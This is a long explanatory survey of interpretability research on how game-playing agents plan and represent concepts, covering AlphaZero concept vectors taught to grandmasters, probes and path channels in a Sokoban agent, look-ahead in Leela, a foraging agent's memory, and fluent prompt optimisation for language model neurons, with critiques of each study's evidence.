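Sharkey's simulator is the researchers' tool, and its episodes do not show what the agent itself predicts. If a network represents future states internally, a decoder might turn those representations into pictures. *Influence-aware Memory Architectures for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) includes a simpler example, which shows the present rather than a predicted future. A decoder reconstructed the whole current game screen fairly well from the memory of an agent that could see only part of it.

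In *Visualizing Neural Network Imagination*, Wichers, Tao and colleagues (2024) looked for states that a network had never seen or been asked to produce. They trained a recurrent network on the Game of Life, in which fixed rules determine how a grid of cells changes at each step. The network received the first grid and learned to output a later one. The researchers then used its decoder to turn the hidden states in between into pictures, which they compared with the true intermediate grids. A picture matched a grid if at least 95% of its cells were correct, and a score of 1 meant that every intermediate grid had its own match.

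The average score was 0.99 with three steps and 0.93 with four. The network also learned the intermediate grids before the final one, which suggests that it was using them to work out the answer. But these networks had extra training that encouraged the encoder and decoder to share a representation. Without it, the three-step score fell to 0.56, so the method partly depends on building a network that is easy to interpret. The idea did not work when Wichers and colleagues tried it on a larger network trained on chess.

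## AlphaZero: extracting chess concepts and teaching them to grandmasters

AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, Go and shogi, searches through possible future positions before it moves. Researchers can therefore read the lines of play it searches without decoding them from a hidden state. Explaining why it chooses one line over another is harder. One group looked for directions in AlphaZero's network that separate the chosen lines from worse ones, then tried to teach the resulting "concepts" to four of the world's best chess players.

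### A network and a tree search

AlphaZero combines a neural network with a Monte Carlo tree search. The network takes a position and outputs a probability for each move and a value, which is the expected result on a scale from −1 (a loss) to 1 (a win). The search uses the network to explore possible continuations.

1. Start from the current position and follow moves already in the tree, each time taking the move with the highest score.
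2. On reaching a new position, add it to the tree and run the network on it.
3. Use the new value to update the average for every move on the path that led there.
4. Repeat many times, then play the move that the search has tried most often.

The score of a move in the first step is

Q + c p √N / (1 + n)

Q is the average value the search has found after the move, n is the number of times it has tried the move, N is the number of times it has visited the position, and c is a constant.

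Suppose c is 1 and the search has visited a position 100 times. It has tried an attacking move (p = 0.6) 79 times, with an average value of 0.10, and a quiet retreat (p = 0.1) 19 times, with an average of 0.20. The attack scores 0.10 + 0.6 × 10/80 = 0.175 and the retreat scores 0.20 + 0.1 × 10/20 = 0.25, so the search tries the retreat next. If the retreat keeps its higher average, AlphaZero will choose it after enough search, although the network alone would have chosen the attack.

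AlphaZero trains by playing against itself. Its network learns to predict the search's move probabilities and the result of the game, so it gradually picks up some of what the search finds. But a strategy may still depend on both the network and the search. For example, a plan that gives something up for a later advantage may appear only in the line that the search builds, and the search relies on the network to evaluate the final position as good. Someone who studies the network alone may therefore explain a move that AlphaZero would not play.

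### Known human concepts in the network

McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, investigated whether AlphaZero had learned human chess concepts even though it was trained without human games. They studied the network without the search, training probes to predict these concepts from each layer's activations at many stages of AlphaZero's training. Some concepts came from the chess engine Stockfish, which has formulas for things like king safety. Others were simpler, such as whether a player still has both bishops.

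The probes recovered many of these concepts, at least in part. Their accuracy was often low for the first 32,000 or so of a million training steps, then rose quickly. McGrath and colleagues also fitted the network's value output with a formula that weights the difference between the two sides in the number of each kind of piece. By 128,000 steps, the weights were close to the values chess players give the pieces. King safety and mobility became important to the value output later than material did.

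Separately trained AlphaZero networks sometimes gave high probabilities to different moves in the same position. In the Ruy Lopez, a common opening, Black has two replies that many players consider equally good. Two of the four trained networks gave one reply a probability of about 90%, while the other two gave the second reply probabilities of 86% and 89%. An explanation of one AlphaZero network may therefore not fit another trained in the same way.

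McGrath and colleagues acknowledge that probes show correlation, not causation. They found that probe accuracy usually stopped rising after about the tenth of the network's 20 main blocks. The later blocks may select moves or compute something not on the list of human concepts. One probe's errors suggested that the network looks slightly ahead, and other researchers later found evidence of look-ahead in the chess network Leela.

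### A concept as a unit of knowledge

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, looked for concepts that were not on any human list. The journal version, *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), defines a concept as a unit of knowledge, where "knowledge" means that it helps with a task and "unit" means that it contains nothing irrelevant. For example, someone who has learned what a beak is can use the concept to find beaks on unfamiliar birds. To test whether something is a concept, one agent can try to teach it to another and see whether the second improves.

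Schut and colleagues assume that a concept corresponds to a direction v in one layer of the network. If z is the list of activations for a position, v·z measures how much of the concept is present. They look for the v that satisfies

minimise |v₁| + |v₂| + …, subject to constraints on v

Minimising this sum tends to make most of the numbers in v exactly zero, which reflects the requirement that a concept should contain nothing irrelevant. The problem is convex, so any solution that a small change cannot improve is also the best overall, a guarantee that activation maximisation lacks.

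The constraints determine what kind of concept the search finds. A static concept is present in a single position, such as having both bishops. For such a concept, the constraint can be that v·z is at least zero for every position known to contain it. Schut and colleagues used static concepts only to check their method against concepts that people had already labelled.

A dynamic concept appears over a sequence of positions, and it needs no labels because the tree search supplies the comparison. Let z⁺ₜ be the activations after t moves of the line that the search prefers, and z⁻ₜ the activations after t moves of an inferior line. The constraint is

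v·z⁺ₜ ≥ v·z⁻ₜ for every t

For example, suppose a layer has only two units and each line lasts two moves.

| Moves played | Preferred line | Inferior line | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (3, 4) | (2, 2) | (1, 2) |
| 2 | (4, 1) | (3, 4) | (1, −3) |

The constraint as printed also allows v = (0, 0), which has the smallest possible sum, so a practical search has to require some minimum gap between the lines. If the gap must be at least 1, the constraints become

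v₁ + 2v₂ ≥ 1

v₁ − 3v₂ ≥ 1

With the first constraint alone, the best vector is (0, 0.5), because the second unit differs most between the lines after one move. But after two moves the second unit is lower in the preferred line, so this vector gives a gap of −1.5 and breaks the second constraint. The best vector under both constraints is (1, 0), because the first unit is higher in the preferred line after both one and two moves.

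Schut and colleagues add constraints by also comparing the preferred line with inferior lines that branch off from it later. When a line is better because it avoids something, such as losing a piece, they reverse the inequality. This is equivalent to changing the sign of v, so the calculation alone can't distinguish a plan that increases one thing from a plan that avoids its opposite.

The method's main attraction is that nobody has to know in advance what to look for. A forum post on the work, *unsupervised methods for concept discovery in alphazero*, connects it with Collin Burns's argument that such methods should scale to systems that surpass humans. But each layer the method searches has 16,384 numbers, and a single position presumably supplies far fewer constraints, so some vector will nearly always fit them, whether or not it means anything. Most of the work is therefore deciding which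 vectors to keep.

### Keeping the concepts that another network can learn

To find difficult ideas, Schut and colleagues started with positions where two versions of AlphaZero, 75 Elo points apart, disagreed about the best move. With that gap, the stronger player should score about 61% of the points. The team then tested whether each concept from these positions could help a weaker network.

1. Find other positions in which the same vector separates the preferred line from an inferior one. These positions are the concept's prototypes.
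2. Choose a student from earlier stages of AlphaZero's training. It must agree with the fully trained teacher on the best move in fewer than 20% of the prototypes.
3. Train the student on some of the prototypes to match the teacher's move probabilities.
4. Check how often the two agree on prototypes that the student has not seen.

Prototypes resemble the dataset examples used for image classifiers, except that each one comes with a line of play. In the examples that Schut and colleagues show, students trained on prototypes learned the concept faster than students trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. After 50 passes through a small set of prototypes, they reached a level that would have taken 10,000 to 250,000 steps of ordinary self-play.

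These students also improved more on random positions than students trained on random positions did. The prototypes were evidently good training for chess in general, which makes it harder to attribute the improvement to one concept. A student can also learn to copy the teacher's moves without representing the vector v. The filter still excludes vectors that fit only the position they came from.

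### Keeping the concepts that human games lack

The other filter compares human games with AlphaZero's. Schut and colleagues ran 17,184 positions from each source through AlphaZero's network and measured the rank of the activations, which is the number of independent directions needed to describe them. For example, the lists (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (1, 1, 0) have rank 2, because the third is the sum of the others. In layer 19, the rank was 8,269 for AlphaZero's games and 7,857 for human games. In layer 23, which belongs to the policy output, it was 6,771 for AlphaZero's games and 6,544 for human games. They looked for concepts in these two layers because the rank was higher for AlphaZero's games in both.

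To score one concept, they tried to rebuild its vector from the main directions in each set of games:

novelty = error using human directions − error using AlphaZero's directions

Suppose v is (3, 4), the main human direction is (1, 0) and AlphaZero's is (0, 1). Approximating v with the human direction leaves an error of 4, and using AlphaZero's leaves an error of 3, so the novelty score is 4 − 3 = 1. The researchers repeated this with different numbers of directions and kept only the concepts that scored above zero every time.

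The teachability filter removed 97.6% of the candidates, and the novelty filter removed 27.1% of the rest, leaving about 17 of every 1,000.

The novelty score shows only that a vector fits the positions in AlphaZero's games better than those in human games. An idea could therefore count as novel even if grandmasters understand it but rarely reach positions that call for it, perhaps because opponents avoid them. The rank also counts directions equally whether activations vary a lot or barely at all along them, so the extra directions need not be extra concepts.

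### Qc1 and a provoked pawn move

In one prototype, White has a queen and rooks placed to attack the black king on f8. Most players would continue the attack by capturing with the rook, Rxh5, and a grandmaster chose this move, according to the preprint by Schut and colleagues. AlphaZero instead retreats the queen to White's back row with Qc1, then regroups the pieces on the other side of the board. This takes pressure off the king and gives Black time to respond, but Schut and colleagues describe it as the only plan that keeps White's advantage.

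For this position, the preferred line begins with Qc1, and a line that begins with Rxh5 can serve as the inferior one. Positions in the Qc1 line must score higher along the vector after each move than those in the Rxh5 line. A vector that measured only immediate pressure on the king would fail this test at the first move. The vector must measure something else that distinguishes the Qc1 line throughout, as well as the preferred lines in the concept's other prototypes. Schut and colleagues roughly describe it as manoeuvring pieces across the whole board, but warn that any such label oversimplifies.

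Another concept shows how hard labelling is. In one of its prototypes, the grandmaster developed a bishop to e3, a natural move. AlphaZero first puts the bishop on g5, provoking Black into advancing a pawn to h6, and then retreats it to e3. In the line that follows, White gives up the queen, conventionally worth 9 points, for a knight and a bishop, together worth 6. White stands better because the pawn move has exposed Black's king, and the sacrifice would lose without it. The comparison works like an intervention, since changing one detail of the position reverses the evaluation.

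In a second prototype of the same concept, AlphaZero makes a quiet queen move to prepare the sacrifice of a pawn in front of its own king. Both plans improve piece placement before an unusual sacrifice, but Schut and colleagues concede that it is not immediately clear exactly what unites them. They also mapped how the concept relates to known ones and found links to space and to recapturing pieces. These links fit the examples but are too general for a player to learn from them when to play such a move.

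### Four grandmasters

All four players were current or former world champions. Schut and colleagues gave each a different set of three or four concepts, 13 in total. The study had three phases.

1. Each grandmaster tried to solve four puzzles for each concept, without being told what the concepts were.
2. The grandmaster saw the same puzzles again, this time with the lines that AlphaZero had calculated.
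3. The grandmaster tried to solve new puzzles for the same concepts.

Each grandmaster saw 36 to 48 puzzles, including the repeats in the second phase. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Before | After | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | +25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +17 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | +9 |

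(The paper gives the last player's gain as 6 points, which would be right for 7 out of 16.)

Together, the players solved 13 of 52 puzzles before the lesson and 24 of 51 after it. They improved on eight concepts, did equally well on three and did worse on two. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept. Schut and colleagues report a standard error of 0.12, which would make chance a very unlikely explanation. But if each concept counts as one observation, the gains and losses imply a standard error of at least 0.3, which makes the improvement less certain.

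Schut and colleagues assigned puzzles to the first and last phases at random, so neither phase was systematically harder. But with only four puzzles per concept in each phase, one or two easy ones could account for much of a player's gain. The researchers call the study a proof of concept and say that statistical conclusions would require a larger one.

A bigger problem is that no comparison group studied AlphaZero's moves in unrelated positions. The first phase may have been good practice for the last. The players may also have learned to distrust the natural move, because the puzzles came from positions chosen to be difficult and the answers were often surprising. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but reply that elite players are less easily influenced because they already search for unusual ideas. That may be true in their own games, but the players still had to learn what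 kind of move solved these puzzles, and the one who went from none to five had the most to gain from learning it.

The researchers trained some of the student networks on random positions as a control, and they could have run a similar control with people. Half of the players would study prototypes of a concept, the other half would study equally surprising AlphaZero moves that did not involve it, and both groups would then solve new puzzles for that concept. If the first group did clearly better, that would show its players had learned more than a general habit of looking for odd moves.

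### What did AlphaZero use, and what did the players learn?

The study provides some evidence that the vectors group positions in a useful way. Training student networks on some of a concept's prototypes helped them with others, and the grandmasters' results also lend some support. These results don't show whether AlphaZero relies on the vectors. Schut and colleagues fit each vector to a choice that the search had already made, so it could reflect anything that accompanies good lines.

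A concept vector might only approximate the network's estimate of how favourable a position is. That estimate should usually be higher along the preferred line, so the vector could meet many of the constraints without representing any particular plan. The advantage of prototypes over random positions counts against this explanation, since a vector for "good position" should select almost any position. But the vector could still represent a mixture of general quality and something more specific.

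Intervening in the network would be a more direct test, and the preprint does include an experiment that amplifies concepts. For the Qc1 position, a researcher could remove the concept's vector from the activations, as Hilton and colleagues removed the buzzsaw direction in CoinRun, and rerun the search. If AlphaZero switched to Rxh5 but still played normally in unrelated positions, that would be good evidence that the vector matters to the plan. DeepMind has not released AlphaZero's code or its games, so outside researchers cannot run this test on the original program.

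The method also misses any concept that does not correspond to a direction. Suppose a concept applies when exactly one of two units is active. Its vector would have to give each unit a positive weight, but then v·z would be highest when both units were active, and the concept does not apply there. Schut and colleagues accept that they may have overlooked such concepts, but point to many earlier studies that found complex concepts represented as directions. They also look for only one concept per plan, although a plan may combine several.

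The players became better at predicting AlphaZero's moves in positions like the ones they had studied. A different but equally good move would have scored nothing, and the study did not test whether the players played stronger chess afterwards.

It is also unclear whether the grandmasters learned the concept that the vector represents. They studied example positions without a description of the concept. This avoids forcing an unfamiliar idea into familiar words, but it leaves no explanation to check. One grandmaster called a plan useful but "not natural", which shows that the player appreciated the idea in that position. Two players could both improve and still disagree about what the examples had in common.

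People have also learned from superhuman programs without using concept vectors. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) recounts that Go players improved after AlphaGo, DeepMind's earlier Go program, partly by moving away from traditional strategies. The grandmasters might have gained as much from a well-chosen collection of AlphaZero's surprising moves.

### Other positions, other levels of skill, and words

Changing the starting setup is one way to test whether a chess concept is general. Chess960 shuffles the back-row pieces at the start, so familiar openings no longer help. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (2025) points out that Schut and colleagues considered only standard chess positions. It examines a different network, rated 2750 in standard chess but closer to amateur level in Chess960. Experts labelled 240 Chess960 positions with six basic concepts to test whether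 the network had learned the concepts themselves or only familiar patterns. AlphaZero may generalise better than that network, but the prototypes cannot show this if they all come from standard chess.

The layers a network uses to process a position can also vary with the level at which it plays. *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (2026) studies Maia-3, which imitates human players instead of trying to play perfectly. The researchers kept its weights fixed and changed only the input that sets the skill level. At higher levels, the network made more use of deeper layers, which they compare with the finding that stronger human players plan further ahead. McGrath and colleagues had compared different stages of training, where the weights also differ. The newer result suggests that even in a single trained network, searching only one or two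 layers could miss concepts that appear in other layers at another level of play.

Press and Golubev (2026) address the lack of words most directly in *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs*. They judge a verbal explanation of a move by whether the motif it describes carries over to new positions. By this measure, leading language models did poorly when asked directly, often because they described superficial features of the board. Press and Golubev's method, BinProp, has the model look for properties that appear in one continuation but not the other. In a 2019 game between Carlsen and Anand, for example, it compares the pawn move Anand played with the one Stockfish preferred.

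BinProp improved the score of every model tested and nearly tripled the average. It also found useful concepts in Go, draughts and shogi without further adjustment. Like Schut and colleagues, Press and Golubev learn from the contrast between a better line and a worse one, but they describe the difference in language that a player can question and apply. However, a language model produces the description by comparing the moves, so the description may explain why a move is good without identifying anything that the chess engine computes.

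## Sokoban and foraging agents: reading plans from memory

Most agents have no search program like AlphaZero's. If such an agent plans, it learned to plan during training, and the plan is somewhere in its activations.

Researchers have looked for such plans in agents that play Sokoban. The player pushes four boxes onto four targets in a small maze and cannot pull them. A box pushed into a corner stays there, so one careless push can make a level impossible long before the player runs out of moves.

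The agent in these studies is a recurrent network called a DRC, a design DeepMind introduced in 2019. Its memory has three layers, each with 32 numbers for every square of the board. The network updates all three layers three times before each move, in steps called ticks. It learns from reward alone, with no built-in procedure for predicting the next board or comparing moves. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) trained a DRC on 900,000 levels, and it solved 97.3% of the new levels they tested.

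### An arrow for every square

For each square, Bush and colleagues asked from which direction the agent would next step onto it and in which direction the agent would next push a box off it. The possible answers to each question were up, down, left, right and never. They found the true answers by letting the agent finish the level.

They then trained linear probes to predict these answers from the agent's memory. For each answer k, a probe has a list of 32 weights, wₖ, and computes

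score of k = wₖ · g

where g is the list of 32 numbers that one layer holds for the square. The answer with the highest score wins. The probe has only 160 parameters and uses the same ones on every square, so it has little capacity to work out a plan by itself.

The correct answer for most squares is "never", so a probe that always gave this answer would look accurate. The researchers therefore used the F1 score:

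F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

For "left", precision is the proportion of the probe's "left" answers that are correct, and recall is the proportion of true "left" squares that it finds. A precision of 0.8 and a recall of 0.5 give an F1 of 0.62. The table shows the average F1 over the five answers for probes that read the second layer of memory. As a control, the researchers trained similar probes on the board itself.

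| What the probe sees | Agent's next step onto the square | Next push of a box off it |
|---|---|---|
| Board, one square | 0.23 | 0.25 |
| Board, 3-by-3 patch | 0.46 | 0.52 |
| Memory, one square | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Memory, 3-by-3 patch | 0.89 | 0.95 |

A larger patch helps the control a lot but hardly helps the memory probe, so the information about a square is mostly stored at that square. However, the control is weak because a linear probe on nine squares cannot solve a puzzle. The network combines information from the whole board, which could help a probe of its memory even if the agent never planned. The probes improved as the agent trained, which is some evidence against this explanation, though a half-trained agent's moves may also be harder to predict.

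The researchers also tested whether the memory holds a list of moves, such as "left in three steps' time". Probes for such a list did only slightly better than the control, even though they had 64 times as many parameters. The memory therefore seems to store the plan as a map.

Bush and colleagues showed the map by drawing the probes' predictions on the board as arrows. The arrows usually formed connected paths from boxes to targets, although some were missing or wrong. In one level, the arrows first ran from a box down a corridor to the nearest target. That route would have failed because the box would have blocked the agent from reaching the side it needed to push from. A few ticks later, the arrows showed a longer route that avoided the corridor.

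### Walking in circles to gain time

If the agent works out its plan gradually, the arrows should become more accurate when it has more time. Bush and colleagues made the agent stand still for the first five steps of 1,000 levels, which gave it 15 extra ticks. The probes' F1 scores rose over these ticks. The agent began to benefit from extra time at about the stage of training when the probes became accurate.

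Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) noticed in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* that the agent sometimes gains time without help by walking in a circle back to where it started, although every step lowers its reward. According to their probe for box movements, the plan changed 60% faster during these circles than at other times. When they trained an agent that could stand still for a smaller penalty, it spent more of this time standing, but the total time it spent in circles stayed the same.

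This is a good explanation of behaviour that looks pointless, and it also fits the agent's mistakes. In some levels, the agent put its first box on a target about four steps too early and risked blocking the rest. Six extra thinking steps prevented this.

The effect does not depend on having three ticks per move. A version with nine layers and one tick solved 94.2% of new levels, and its plan also improved when the agent had to wait. Bush and colleagues also report preliminary signs of planning in a network with no memory between moves, where the arrows developed from one layer to the next.

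### Does the agent use the plan?

A probe shows that information is present in the agent's memory, but the agent might not use it. One layer could accurately encode the agent's next moves even if the layers that compute its actions don't use that information. To test this, researchers have to change the encoded moves and see whether the agent's behaviour changes too.

Bush and colleagues did this by adding a probe's weights to the memory at a square:

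g′ = g + wₖ

Suppose g is (3, 1), the weights for "right" are (1, 0) and those for "down" are (0, 2). The scores are 3 for "right" and 2 for "down". Adding the weights for "down" changes g to (3, 3), and the scores become 3 and 6.

They designed levels with a short route and a long one. Without interference, the agent took the short route. They then added the weights for "never" along the short route and the weights for the appropriate direction at the start of the long one. An attempt counted as successful if the agent solved the level by the long route. The table compares the probes' weights with random lists of numbers of similar size.

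| Layer edited | Agent's route, probe | Agent's route, random | Box's route, probe | Box's route, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

Random edits often succeeded too, so disturbing the memory is sometimes enough to divert the agent. Edits using the probes' weights worked much better, especially in the third layer. In the examples Bush and colleagues show, these edits also changed arrows on squares the researchers had not edited. Those changes are more informative than changes on the edited squares, because adding a probe's weights at a square tends to change that probe's output there whether or not the agent uses the information.

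These levels were simple, and the researchers repeated the "never" edit at every step. Taufeeque and colleagues ran a more demanding test on difficult levels, making the smallest edit that raised a chosen direction's score to a set level. The table shows how well their probes predicted the agent's future and how often the edits changed its behaviour as intended. In the last column, an edit counts as a success if any of the alternative directions worked.

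| Probe | F1 | Intended change, average | At least one alternative worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction of box movement | 86.4% | 49.3% | 82.5% |
| Direction of agent movement | 72.3% | 7.1% | 20.7% |

The probe for the agent's movements predicts them fairly well, but using it to edit the memory usually has no effect, so the evidence that the agent uses its plan is much stronger for boxes. Even with boxes, the agent usually returned to a better plan once the edits stopped. Taufeeque and colleagues suggest that editing one square leaves contradictory information at the others. Bush and colleagues edited several squares along a route, which may partly explain their higher success rates.

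### How the network draws the arrows

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) later found, in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, that they could read the plan without a probe. They inspected all 96 channels in the memory and labelled 59 as path channels. In a "right" channel for boxes, for example, high activation at a square means the agent will push a box right from there.

To check the labels, the researchers erased what the path channels had stored from the previous step but let these channels respond to the current board. The share of levels solved fell by 57.6%. It fell by 41.3% when they did the same to 37 randomly chosen path channels, compared with 10.5% for the 37 other channels. The plan is therefore mainly in the path channels, though the others matter too.

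The network's weights show how it builds a route. Suppose a box is at the left end of a row of five squares and a target at the right end. The agent has to push the box right from squares 1, 2, 3 and 4. The box activates the "right" channel at square 1, and the target activates it at square 4. Other weights then extend the route by one square from each end, which fills in squares 2 and 3 in one round. Extending the route only from the box would take three rounds.

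If square 3 is a wall, pushing right from square 2 is impossible, so the channel becomes negative at square 2. The same weights that extend a route backwards carry this negative value to square 1, and the route disappears. Directions also compete at each square. In a simplified version, each direction's activation drops by half of the other's in every round. If "down" starts at 1.0 and "right" at 0.9, then after three rounds "down" is at 0.29 and "right" is below zero. When the researchers cut the connections between the two directions in a level with two equally good routes, both routes stayed active.

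This is the most detailed explanation of a learned strategy in any of the agents discussed so far, and it led to a successful prediction. The agent had trained only on 10-by-10 boards, but it solved a 40-by-40 level after the researchers made its route-extending weights 1.4 times as strong. The main analysis covers one trained network, but the researchers found the same mechanisms in four others.

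The researchers could not label 21 channels. It is also less obvious how the mechanism would reject the corridor route, where nothing blocks the box but the agent cannot get behind it.

The researchers also disagree with their earlier work about what to call this process. In 2024, the group defined search as generating several plans, evaluating their predicted outcomes and choosing the best, and found little evidence that the agent did this. The 2025 paper calls the agent a mesa-optimiser, a trained network that pursues a goal through its own internal reasoning. The agent chooses between routes by comparing activations at individual squares. It has no measure of a route's length, but it tends to choose short routes because they connect first. The researchers used this to make the agent take the longer of two routes. "Planning" seems a fair description, but whether the stronger term "mesa-optimiser"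 applies depends heavily on its definition.

The 2025 paper also concludes that probes find "a predictive, not causal representation". This is too strong for boxes, where editing the channels directly worked in 86.3% of cases and using the probe in 82.5%. For the agent's own movements, the difference was large, 53.2% to 20.7%.

### Look-ahead in Leela

In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied the network from Leela, a chess program similar to AlphaZero, without its tree search. They chose tactical puzzles that the network solved and that are hard to judge without considering later moves. They used activation patching, which replaces some of the activations from one run with those from another and measures the effect on the output. Activations at squares to which pieces would move later in the best line had an unusually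 large effect on the network's choice of its next move.

This is causal evidence, but Jenner and colleagues used puzzles where look-ahead was likely and did not test whether the network compares different lines of play. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, reports that the network considers several lines and processes information about positions up to seven moves ahead, though this varies greatly between positions.

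A plan can affect the output without deciding the move. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) repeats the analysis on puzzles whose solutions the network "forgets". It argues that look-ahead still works normally in these cases but is then overridden. If that is right, a researcher could correctly decode the network's look-ahead and still predict the wrong move.

### An agent that forages

In Sokoban, the agent sees the whole board, so it never has to remember where anything is. *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis* studies a setting where memory matters more. In its game, ForageWorld, an agent sees only 9 by 11 squares of a 96 by 96 world. It has to find cows and water, avoid predators and sleep. Cows live in patches that run out and slowly recover, so it helps to remember several patches. The agent starts each new life in a new world.

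The reward at each step is

0.1 × [1 + sign(health − 5) + sign(food − 5) + sign(drink − 5) + sign(energy − 5)]

where the sign is 1 for a positive number and −1 for a negative one. The paper says the reward is positive only when all four levels are above half. By this formula, though, an agent with one low level still earns 0.1 × (1 + 3 − 1) = 0.3.

The agent has a hidden state of 512 numbers. In the main experiments, the researchers also trained it to estimate its position relative to its starting point. In a new world, the agent made widening loops around its starting point, similar to the search paths of ants and bees. Later it travelled more directly between patches it had already visited. The researchers used a method from animal ecology to divide its movements into three types by step size and turning angle. Short movements were common near food, and medium ones often occurred near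 predators.

To find out what attracts the agent to a patch, the researchers fitted a statistical model to 7,978 decisions by five agents:

log [p / (1 − p)] = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …

Here p is the probability that the agent returns to the patch, each x describes part of the patch's history, and each b is the weight on that part.

| History of the patch | Coefficient b |
|---|---|
| Time since the last visit | −0.598 |
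| Cows seen there | 0.531 |
| Error in the agent's estimate of its position | 0.095 |
| Encounters with predators | −0.093 |
| How often the agent ate there | −0.080 |
| Length of earlier stays | −0.064 |
| How often the agent drank there | 0.007 (not significant) |

The agent evidently prefers patches that it visited recently and where it saw many cows. But the model predicts individual choices poorly. Its overall fit implies that it typically gave the actual outcome a probability of about 53%, hardly better than a coin toss. The model also leaves out distance. A patch the agent has just left is usually close, so the preference for recent patches may partly be a preference for nearby ones.

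### Where will the agent be in 50 steps?

The researchers next trained linear decoders to predict the agent's position at other times from its hidden state. They fitted the decoders to the first three-quarters of each episode and tested them on the rest. The decoders beat the baseline for positions up to 50 to 100 steps into the past or future. The researchers take this as evidence of planning. In an article about the work, they write that the agent plans visits to patches up to hundreds of steps ahead.

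The decoding results do not extend that far, and even over the shorter range they are weak evidence of a plan. The baseline was the average distance the agent moves in the same time, which is roughly the error of guessing that it will stay put. Someone who knew only its current position could do better. For example, an agent near the right-hand edge will probably be further left in 50 steps, because it has little room to go right. A fairer comparison would be with a decoder given the agent's current position and recent movements. If the hidden state still predicted the future position better than that decoder, it would have to contain something more, such as a destination.

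The position information also depends on the extra training task. Without that task, the decoders did no better than the baseline, but the agent still moved in much the same way and performed worse only in large worlds. The decoded map therefore cannot be what produces the looping paths in general, although it may help the agent find its way over long distances.

The ForageWorld study has no experiment like the edited routes in Sokoban. Agents without memory got stuck in small loops and died sooner, which shows that agents need memory but not what they use it for. A direct test would be to shift the encoded position by, say, 20 squares while the agent is returning to a patch. If the agent uses the map to navigate, it should miss the patch by about that distance.

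### Choosing what to look for

A probe can find only what a researcher has trained it to find. Bush and colleagues guessed that the Sokoban agent's plan would concern individual squares, and they were right. They acknowledge that their method also assumes a square's information is stored at the matching place in the memory and that a linear probe can read it. An agent with a different kind of network might store its plan differently. The method for finding AlphaZero's concepts needs no labels, but people must still work out what the concepts mean.

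Even the successful probes missed part of the plan. Two boxes sometimes have to cross the same square in different directions, but the probes predict only the next push from each square, so they cannot represent both pushes. Taufeeque and colleagues went through every channel and found some that hold the second push well before the first has happened. After the first push, the network transfers this information to the channels for imminent moves.

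Bush and colleagues suggest applying their method to Breakout. A researcher could probe for the bricks the agent will remove over its next ten hits, watch whether a tunnel takes shape in the activations, and then edit them to make the agent dig somewhere else. This could provide evidence of a plan that heat maps of the tunnel could not, but the researcher would already have to suspect that the agent digs tunnels.

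## Language models playing Diplomacy: optimised text and sparse features

A language model that plays a negotiation game such as Diplomacy writes messages to other players and notes to itself, so its strategy can partly be read in its text. But one training run can produce more text than anyone could read. Researchers can also look inside the model by searching for text that strongly activates part of it, as DeepDream does with images, or by breaking its activations into thousands of features and seeing which ones change during training.

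### Why DeepDream does not carry over to text

DeepDream works because pixel values can be changed gradually. A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, so "cat" can't be changed gradually into "dog". The model converts each token into a list of numbers, called its embedding, and a gradient can adjust those numbers. But the adjusted embedding usually doesn't match any token, and replacing it with the nearest one that does can lose most of the activation.

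The gradient can still suggest which token to try. If g is the gradient of the activation with respect to the embedding at one position, replacing token u with token v changes the activation by roughly

g · (e_v − e_u)

where e_u and e_v are the two embeddings. Suppose g is (3, −1), and the embeddings are (1, 0) for "cat", (0, 1) for "dog" and (2, 1) for "car". Replacing "cat" with "dog" should lower the activation by 4, and replacing it with "car" should raise it by 2. However, a swap is too large a jump for this estimate to be reliable, so the search has to run the model on each candidate to find out what really happens.

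### Searching for text that people can read

Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar (2024), in *Fluent dreaming for language models*, built a search on this estimate. Without restrictions it produces gibberish, much as the image search produces noise, so they subtract a penalty for improbable text:

maximise f(t) − λS(t), where S(t) = −(1/n) Σ ln p(tᵢ | earlier tokens)

Here f(t) is the activation on prompt t, n is the number of tokens, and p is the probability that a language model assigns to each token given the preceding ones. S is therefore the average surprise. A token with probability 0.5 contributes 0.69 to the sum, and one with probability 0.001 contributes 6.9. Ordinary 12-token passages have an average S of about 3.7.

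No single λ suits every unit. The method, Evolutionary Prompt Optimization (EPO), therefore uses eight values between 0.1 and 10 at once.

1. Start with eight random prompts of 12 tokens.
2. For each prompt, use the gradient to rank every token in the vocabulary at every position, and keep the best 512 for each position.
3. Make 32 copies of each prompt, replacing one token in each copy with one of these candidates.
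4. Run the model on all 256 copies. For each value of λ, keep the copy with the highest score.
5. Repeat for 300 rounds. Every 30 rounds, discard all but one prompt, which helps the search to leave a dead end.

One neuron in the model Pythia-12B responds to phrases that introduce examples. The prompt "Use this to program to a specific frequency, so for example" gives it an activation of 7.34, with a surprise of 3.48. A nearly meaningless string ending in "example" gives an activation of 10.16, with a surprise of 8.16. With λ at 0.5, the string scores higher than the readable prompt, 6.08 to 5.60. Raising λ to 1 reverses the order, with the prompt at 3.86 and the string at 2.00.

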